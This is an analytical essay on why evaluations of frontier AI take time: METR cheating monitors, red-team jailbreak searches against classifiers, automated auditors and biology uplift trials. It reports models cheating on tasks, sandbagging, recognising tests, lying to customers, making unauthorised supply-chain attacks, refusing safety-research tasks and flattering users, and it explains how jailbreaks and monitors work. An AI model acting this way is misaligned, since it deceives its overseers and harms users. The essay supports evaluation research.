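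Cheating had affected the results much less seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Counting the 14 cheating runs as failures lowered that model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. Sol cheated more often, and it was strong enough for its result to depend on the few longest tasks.

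METR also needed more precision by the time it tested Sol. In its report on Codex-Max, METR judged that even a time horizon of 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophes it was studying. A rough measurement was enough for GPT-5, because its entire interval lay below five hours, but Sol's interval extended to 40 hours under the standard rule.

METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies heavily on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that progress has not suddenly sped up. METR's tests could have checked that assumption, but their results for Sol were not reliable enough.

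Repeating the runs would not have settled the matter, because Sol would probably have cheated again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might have helped. Repairing the tasks might also have helped. Either fix would have required finding the loopholes, changing the tasks and running the model again, and Sol might still have found new loopholes.

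### Whether models can read the transcripts

Sol's runs could finish quickly, but people still had to work out what happened in them. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need nine hours to read an hour of its output. Reviewers can skim and divide the runs among themselves, but METR can't read everything closely each time it tests a model.

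METR's experience with Codex-Max is good evidence for having another model read the runs. The monitoring model cut the number of runs that people had to read from 385 to 27. On a separate collection of known cheating by other models, it caught 95% of the cases. If it did as well on Codex-Max, it missed about one cheating run.

However, people reviewed the 27 runs the monitor flagged and rejected 13 of the flags. Without their check, METR would have marked nearly twice as many runs as cheating. The 95% figure also comes from cheating that METR already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor finds new kinds of cheating. Misses also add up when cheating is common. If a model cheated in 200 runs, a monitor that caught 95% of them would miss ten, and METR would count each as a success. If a few of those were on the longest tasks, they could change the time horizon by hours.

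The amount of human work also grows with the number of flagged runs. Suppose two reviewers each spend an hour on every flagged run. At the rate for Codex-Max, 1,000 runs would produce about 70 flags, and ten reviewers would finish in less than two working days. If the monitor flagged 400 runs, the same ten reviewers would need two weeks. Forty reviewers could finish in two or three days, if METR could find that many who understood the tasks.

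Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than cheating. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about doing badly on purpose. It also flagged seven runs in transcripts from Codex-Max, but people judged all seven to be false alarms. METR needs the developer's permission to see a model's raw reasoning, and reading that reasoning faster would not help if the model stopped writing down its intentions.

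Test designers can remove some of the reading by making cheating harder. In MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI, the scoring software copies the model's program to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so the model can't pass by calling it. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a program that only stores the right answers fails. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current setup. Where this approach applies, it is probably better than a monitor because designers do the work before they receive the model.

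It applies when software can check exactly whether a result is correct. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a person's review. The open-ended tasks in METR's November update depend even more on judgement. In one of them, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which suggests they may also do poorly at judging the disputed transcripts.

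Automatic review can save reviewers most of the reading when cheating is rare and easy to recognise. For Sol, a perfect monitor would have identified every run in which the model cheated. METR's staff would still have had to decide what those runs showed about the model's ability, and for several of the longest tasks they had no runs without cheating.

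## Red teaming: hours of attack, days of repair

METR can prepare its tasks before a model arrives, but a red team has to work out many of its attacks on the model itself. A red team tries to get past a model's safeguards or make it misbehave. The most serious find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests.

A developer that wants 800 hours of red teaming can hire one expert for a hundred eight-hour days, or a hundred experts for one day. If both plans find the same flaws, the developer can shorten the search to a day.

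### A hundred attackers for a day

The simplest model treats each hour of attack as a lottery ticket. As with rare failures in repeated runs, if every hour has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one find is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(person-hours)

If each hour of red teaming has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, 800 hours give a 55% chance of finding one and 3,000 hours give a 95% chance. Only the total number of hours matters, so two plans with the same total are equally good.

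However, real attackers repeat one another's attempts. Suppose there are 4,000 ideas worth trying, only one works, and a person can try 40 a day. One attacker who keeps notes gets through the whole list in a hundred days. A hundred attackers who each pick 40 ideas at random cover only about 63% of the list in a day, because many pick the same ideas. The overlap is probably greater in practice, since most people start with well-known methods. A coordinator could reduce it by dividing up the list, but nobody has a complete list.

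Good attacks also build on earlier ones. Suppose a jailbreak takes three discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes a lone attacker 50 hours on average. One person working for 800 hours is almost certain to make all three. A hundred people working separately for eight hours each have about a 6% chance that any one of them will make all three. They would do as well as the lone attacker if they shared every discovery immediately and all moved on to the next, but people competing for a prize have good reason not to share.

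The lone attacker has a different weakness, which is having only one person's skills. If a jailbreak needs knowledge that one expert in fifty has, a group of a hundred experts has an 87% chance of including someone who has it.

### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of software that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks any content forbidden by a written list of principles. The search for weaknesses was long and thinly spread in one trial, and short and intensive in the other.

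In the earlier trial, a bounty programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in two months. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. This demo had eight questions, all about chemical weapons.

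| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | About 16 | About 11 |
| Calendar length | Two months | Seven days |
| First answers to all questions | Never | Day six |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

On the sixth and seventh days of the demo, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal. The Decoder (2025) quotes a 9 February post in which Anthropic's Jan Leike announced the first success on all eight questions and put the effort so far at about 3,700 hours, roughly the final total.

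The two trials can't show whether a week of intensive testing is better than two months of sparser testing. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour trial would still find none 44% of the time. The trials also used different versions of the classifiers and different numbers of questions.

The timing of the four passes is better evidence against the lottery model. If every hour had the same chance of success and participants spread their effort evenly, all four would fall in the last two days less than 1% of the time. The effort was probably uneven, and Anthropic didn't announce prizes until the third day. Still, we would expect late success if attackers needed several days to learn how the classifiers reacted. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody got through. Some searches take much longer. Testers of GPT-4 reportedly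 found some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

Anthropic made the demo easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix vulnerabilities as they appeared. Fast feedback lets testers learn more in a short time but makes it harder to estimate how long a real attacker would need.

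### Short windows for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

External evaluators of Anthropic's models have had about as much time as the demo's participants, or less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and had eight days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week, including at least two or three days of red teaming, according to the system-card passages that miclchen collected. Anthropic released the model on 24 November.

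CAISI's red team examined whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and ideas for new biological threats. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, biological red teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model, trained not to refuse. Anthropic compared the snapshot's automated test scores with the released model's and concluded that the snapshot performed as well.

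This saves calendar time, and the comparison is probably good enough for biological knowledge, which benchmarks measure fairly directly. Behaviour can change more between snapshots. AISI noted that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. By the end of training, the two models did so about equally often, so the early finding did not hold for the released model.

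AISI spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026, and concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, AISI found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. AISI probably managed this in three days because it had already studied the same behaviour in the older models.

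AISI acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not looked at other risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). A model that sabotaged research very rarely, or only when it was confident of escaping notice, could have passed. More parallel runs would help detect rare sabotage, but not sabotage that occurs only in situations AISI hadn't thought to create.

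The refusals also show how slow a repair can be. AISI had noticed them in the older models, although no Anthropic employee had reported being held up by them. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended three or four days before that model's release. Anthropic reproduced the problem and worked on it for Opus 4.6, which came out more than two months later. On Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14%.

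### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it saw no extreme misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it wrote with Anthropic, Apollo stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

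Extra computing power would not have solved this, because repeating the same tests would have produced more transcripts open to the same doubt. A larger team could have designed several new tests at once, but the researchers would have had to try each one on the model and revise it if the model still recognised it as a test. AISI's results suggest that this could take many rounds. When AISI showed Opus 4.6 a real conversation and a simulated one, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

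Evaluators can still report findings when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment by Apollo in which 22% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. Apollo published its findings on deception and sabotage but warned that the model's suspicion complicated some of them. For Opus 4.6, however, Apollo judged that the tests it had were not informative enough to support even a qualified conclusion.

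### Six hours to break GPT-5.5

AISI needed much less time to get past the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI confirms that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI did test the final safeguards against serious cyber jailbreaks from other outside red teams, and the safeguards blocked every jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but it doesn't show whether AISI could have found another universal jailbreak with six more hours.

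The simple model also counts everyone's hours as equal, which they clearly aren't. Participants in Anthropic's demo spent thousands of hours to find one universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts spent six hours, though on a different model, different safeguards and a different subject.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way past every system it tested. If the six hours for GPT-5.5 grew by the same factor, one expert would need 240 hours, or 30 working days. The search could then fill a testing window, though for now repairs take more of the time.

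### Find, fix and retest

After a red team reports a jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it and work out which part of the safeguards failed. Engineers then change the model's training, the rules, or the software that monitors its answers. They rerun the old attack and check that harmless requests still get through. Finally, the red team attacks the new version, since a fix for one attack may not stop a similar one.

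Suppose each round takes one day of searching, five days of repair and one day of checking, so five rounds take 35 days. With ten times as many attackers, the search might take a tenth of a day, which would save 4.5 days over the five rounds. Halving the repair time would save 12.5 days.

Red teamers can keep attacking the old version while engineers repair several holes at once. But each retest has to wait for its repair, so even with unlimited staff the work takes at least as long as one repair and one retest, plus another of each whenever a retest finds a new hole that the developer decides to close.

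Repair times vary widely. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the fixes included changes to products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Anthropic expects to adapt its classifiers quickly, because engineers can change the written principles and generate new training examples from them.

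A repair can also block harmless requests. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could get in the way of harmless users. Developers can quickly check how often a repair does this. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, Anthropic's lighter classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Against 10,000 machine-generated attacks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But these results did not rule out the universal jailbreak that a participant found in the demo.

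OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes more than a month of testing by four private red-teaming organisations, which got access on 3 June. OpenAI changed the safeguards as their reports came in and dealt with all their findings before launch. Many testers had worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew how the safeguards worked and what OpenAI counted as a violation.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every one, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one. The rounds ended because OpenAI chose to release the model, though AISI still expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

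There is a reasonable case for releasing a model in this state. AISI could see the monitoring software's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and its live verdicts, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI can also ban suspicious accounts and fix new holes after release. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking each of four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000.

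That estimate covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran, though, and a better attack could be cheaper. AISI's results are stronger evidence that vulnerabilities remained, while FAR.AI's are more useful for estimating what an outsider would have to spend to find one. Neither set of results shows how long a determined group of experts without inside access would need.

Developers can spread the cycle of attack and repair over a longer period. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period and promised to keep running automated attacks after the full launch. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new automated attacks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Reruns are fast and catch old vulnerabilities that have returned. Finding new vulnerabilities requires a fresh search, such as the bounty in Anthropic's *Testing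 our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of its classifiers.

Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations tie up the developer's staff, who have to oversee them, and can interfere with release schedules. They suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work. This could save days of waiting between rounds, even if the repairs took just as long.

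### What automated auditors have taken over

AI models now do much of the broad search for misbehaviour. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri gives an auditor model a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor writes messages to the model under test, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Other models then score the transcript. Bloom, another open-source Anthropic tool, takes one behaviour that a researcher specifies and generates scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

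Anthropic's internal audits use a method similar to Petri's. Anthropic ran about 1,800 investigations for Opus 4.5, three for each of some 600 starting instructions, and about 2,400 for Opus 4.6. If each investigation took half an hour, enough computers could run all 2,400 at once and finish in half an hour. One person spending half an hour on each would need 150 working days. People still spent many person-days writing the instructions, but Anthropic can reuse them for later models.

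A search that builds on its own findings takes longer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran twenty auditor agents at once, collected their findings, had a model propose twenty new directions, and then ran another twenty agents, repeating this about fifty times. If each round took half an hour, fifty rounds would take 25 hours. Adding agents would let each round explore more, but the rounds would still have to run one after another. A similar search on Opus 4.5, with thirty rounds of ten agents, found some kinds of failure that Anthropic had not seen before.

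Automated auditors can also start before a model is finished. Anthropic ran them on earlier versions of Opus 4.5 during training and found two cases where the model left troubling information out of its answer. Finding a problem then gives engineers more time to fix it before release.

People still find problems that these audits miss. AISI noticed the refusals of safety research, and Andon Labs found another problem while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds, and it did such things more often than earlier models had. Anthropic's audit had rated it about level with Opus 4.5 on deceiving users. The simulation's instructions pushed the model hard towards profit, which may explain some of the difference.

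An audit's findings also depend on its setting. Anthropic's standard audit took place in text. In a small pilot, the auditor could give Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet, and the model helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the pilot, so the weakness dated back to at least the previous model. The auditor could expose it only after people had built the simulated desktop.

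Average scores can also hide serious cases, because a model that often does something mildly bad can score the same as one that occasionally does something terrible. Anthropic's staff read the Opus 4.6 transcripts with the worst misuse scores and found rare cases where the model gave significant help with making explosives and illegal drugs.

The scoring model may be biased as well. Anthropic asked several models to rate the safety of a transcript, telling them that either Claude or another company's model had produced it. Sonnet 4.5, which had scored the audit of Opus 4.5, was more lenient when told the transcript was Claude's. For the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.5, whose bias in this test was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

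Automated tools search for jailbreaks too. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to attack GPT-5.6. Divided evenly among 10,000 such processors, that work would take about three days. The best attack from this search succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

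AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round, which shows that a very large automated search, followed by a successful repair, left vulnerabilities that experts could find in hours. The testers had inside access and may have used automated tools of their own, so the result isn't a direct comparison of human and automated red teaming.

New tests can also reveal problems after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. On 28 September, AISI reported on a new evaluation of supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that other people rely on. In the simulations, Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

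## Trials with people: eight weeks in a laboratory, two days at a desk

An uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model, can show whether a beginner who follows the model's advice will succeed in a laboratory. An automated auditor can't show this, even though it can hold thousands of conversations with the model at once.

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a working biology laboratory. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and by the time the results appeared, newer AI models had replaced the ones tested. Anthropic's pre-release trials are much shorter because participants only write a plan, which nobody carries out.

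### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

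Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to choose the procedures, equipment and materials themselves. They warmed up by measuring small amounts of liquid, then had four tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

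The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
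| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the comparison is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have either cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

None of the differences on single tasks after the warm-up was statistically significant either, though the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large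 benefit unlikely.

Quicker methods would have suggested that AI helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Experts expected a large effect in the laboratory too. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before anyone knew the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, predicted 16%.

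### More than a year of work

A METR researcher helped lead the trial, and METR (2026) reports that four people worked on it for over a year. The laboratory sessions took only eight weeks of that time.

| Stage | Dates | Effect of more participants |
|---|---|---|
| Design, pilot runs and ethics approval | Before 26 June 2025 | None |
| Recruitment | Before 26 June 2025 | More people to find and screen |
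| Safety training and four hours of AI training | Before the first session | None, with enough trainers |
| Laboratory work | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | A more precise result, after the same eight weeks |
| Analysis and writing | Until 18 February 2026 | More notebooks and transcripts to read |

A team can do everything that comes before the laboratory work, and prepare some of the analysis, without having the model. Active Site wrote its analysis code before finding out who was in which group, so the main comparison probably didn't take long once the data were complete. The paper still came out almost six months after the last session.

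By then, nearly eight months had passed since participants first used the models. METR counted four launches of frontier models during the trial. Active Site gave the AI group GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the group's results come from a mix of models. Before the paper appeared, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

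### Whether a bigger trial would have been faster

Active Site planned for about 75 people per group because its pilot runs suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 8.57 is the value for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The expected rates give about 72 people per group, close to Active Site's figure. But the internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, and detecting a doubling from that rate would require about 350 people per group, or 700 in all.

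Active Site's laboratory handled 153 people in eight weeks, in morning and afternoon shifts. It would need five rounds, or 40 weeks, to handle 700. Five such laboratories could do the same work in eight weeks. Extra space and staff can therefore save 32 weeks, but they can't shorten the first round.

Longer days would not fully make up for fewer weeks. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, which would fit into four weeks of eight-hour days. But participants had to keep their cells alive through three rounds of growth before they could start on the virus, and longer hours don't make cells grow faster. Participants also waited up to a day for an outside company to read the DNA they had assembled. With half as many nights, they would have had fewer chances to try again after a failure. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may even need to last longer than eight weeks.

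A two-week trial would also have missed changes in how useful participants thought AI was. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has run shorter trials since at least 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, mentions a controlled trial in the Claude 4 report that measured how much AI helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. It says such trials can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

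Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours, equivalent to two working days, to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virus research. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

| Model used | People | Days in which to spend the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
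|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But its best procedure still contained two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the group had averaged fewer than 1.8.

People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, this could be chance. The Opus 4.5 group also had the same working hours spread over an extra, fourth day, and the additional night to think may have helped. The trial can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra day.

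Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the procedure by itself, as an agent, five times. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the people who used the model. Agents need no recruitment and can all work at once, so they could replace some planning trials. But they can't show whether a person would notice the model's mistakes or add new ones.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours each to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

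Anthropic's later exercises kept the 16-hour limit but changed the comparison. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and asked each team for a strategy against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the result suggests that generalists with AI can nearly keep up with specialists with AI. The exercise didn't measure how much either kind of team would have achieved without the model, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

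The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes trials with larger groups of 16 participants in each of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

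Graders can make such an estimate in far less than 15 working days. To check it, Anthropic would need a comparison group to do the work without the model, which would take the full 15 days if the graders are right. A full comparison therefore takes longer as models save people more time.

### From a written plan to a laboratory

A plan with a critical mistake will fail if someone follows it exactly, so a two-day writing trial can show that a model hasn't yet made its user competent. A good plan is much weaker evidence that the user would succeed. Anthropic warns of a significant gap between having even a perfect written procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

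The Active Site trial shows how much each part can matter. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to examine the DNA task, in which people had to pick the right pieces from a collection before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The models had often given incorrect advice. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) completed the task.

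If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, the success rate for the whole AI group would have been 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice could have made a large difference even if nobody's laboratory skills improved.

A planning trial could have identified the 31 people who chose the wrong pieces or method, but not the 17 who chose correctly and still failed. It would also have missed anyone who started with a bad plan and corrected it after an experiment failed. Active Site let people try each task as many times as they liked, and a real attacker could do the same.

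### A month with a chatbot

Some studies take weeks because they measure the effects of weeks of use on people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study by OpenAI and MIT, followed 981 people for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

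The researchers could have collected the same number of person-days in one day from about 27,500 people. But they would have learned how people feel after one day with a chatbot, which is too short for a habit to form. Asking each participant to send a month's messages in a day wouldn't work either, because such intense use could affect people differently.

By the same reasoning, a four-week study can't detect dependence that takes six months to develop. The number of participants also limits what a study can detect. If none of the 981 had suffered a given severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million people in a service with a billion users. Developers have to look for rarer effects in data from millions of users after release.

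### Recruiting and getting approval in advance

A developer could keep a pool of screened and trained participants, so that a trial could start as soon as a model was ready. According to METR, finding people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and METR says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

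Each beginner can take part only once. Anyone who had completed Active Site's 39 sessions, for example, would exceed its limit on previous experience. Two trials a year with 700 people each would use up 1,400 beginners. Experts can take part again, but they learn the task and the models' usual mistakes, so a later group may do better for reasons unrelated to the new model.

METR also suggests that, if developers ever need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and take in new participants as new models come out. Suppose 20 people start each week and half of them get the newest model. Putting 80 people in the AI group would take eight weekly intakes, and the last of them would finish 15 weeks after the model arrived. If all 160 people started on the first day, they would finish in eight weeks. The laboratory could instead switch everyone already there to the new model, but then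 the results would mix several models, as they did when Active Site added GPT-5.

An ethics board could likewise approve a design in advance, with the model to be named later. But designs often need changes once participants start work. On the second day of its trial, Active Site added an easier standard for the warm-up because so few participants were passing. After the trial, but before the team knew who had been in which group, it lowered the threshold for success in the virus task. The ethics board had to approve all amendments to the protocol.

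A stronger model may also need a new review. A board willing to let beginners use a model that often gave bad advice might reasonably hesitate to let them use one that gives good advice. No one can approve publication in advance, either. Active Site's advisers assessed the risks of publishing before they authorised it, and they could hardly have done so without seeing the results.

### Testing an earlier model and arguing forward

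When there is no time for a trial with the final model, a developer can use an earlier version and argue that the result still holds. Anthropic did this with its red teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview, as it had for Opus 4.5. Both times, it used automated test scores to argue that the released model's dangerous abilities were similar to those of the earlier version.

The same argument can be applied from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its conclusion about new kinds of weapons partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below Anthropic's danger threshold. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

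This saves weeks, but it relies on automated tests to show that nothing important has changed. The Active Site trial gives good reason to doubt that they can. In 2025, models that beat experts on biology questions gave beginners little measurable help in completing the core tasks. Automated tests could also understate a change, because a model with only slightly better scores might no longer make the mistake that had held most people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and handle poorly written questions much better. They think new trials could find more uplift.

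After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7%. Most of them had overestimated AI the first time, so they may have overcorrected.

Small improvements also add up. If each of five models is 10% more helpful than the one before, and the developer dismisses each step as minor, the fifth is 61% more helpful than the model last tested with people. Mowshowitz expects some model to bring a sudden jump in ability and doubts that Anthropic's planning trials will detect it in advance.

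Reasoning from an earlier model to a newer one is safer when the earlier model already seemed dangerous. Anthropic assumes that its most capable models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, although it isn't certain that they can. It therefore doesn't need a new trial to justify safeguards against that risk. If the assumption is wrong, the safeguards restrict legitimate researchers' work unnecessarily.

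METR proposes detailed trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. A model released just after one trial began might wait six months for the next, and then at least eight weeks for a result. If that result was worse than the benchmarks had suggested, the developer could tighten the model's safeguards. METR accepts that this works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the release can be reversed. A release can't be reversed once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

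## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and the replay of real conversations

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

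### Five days in April

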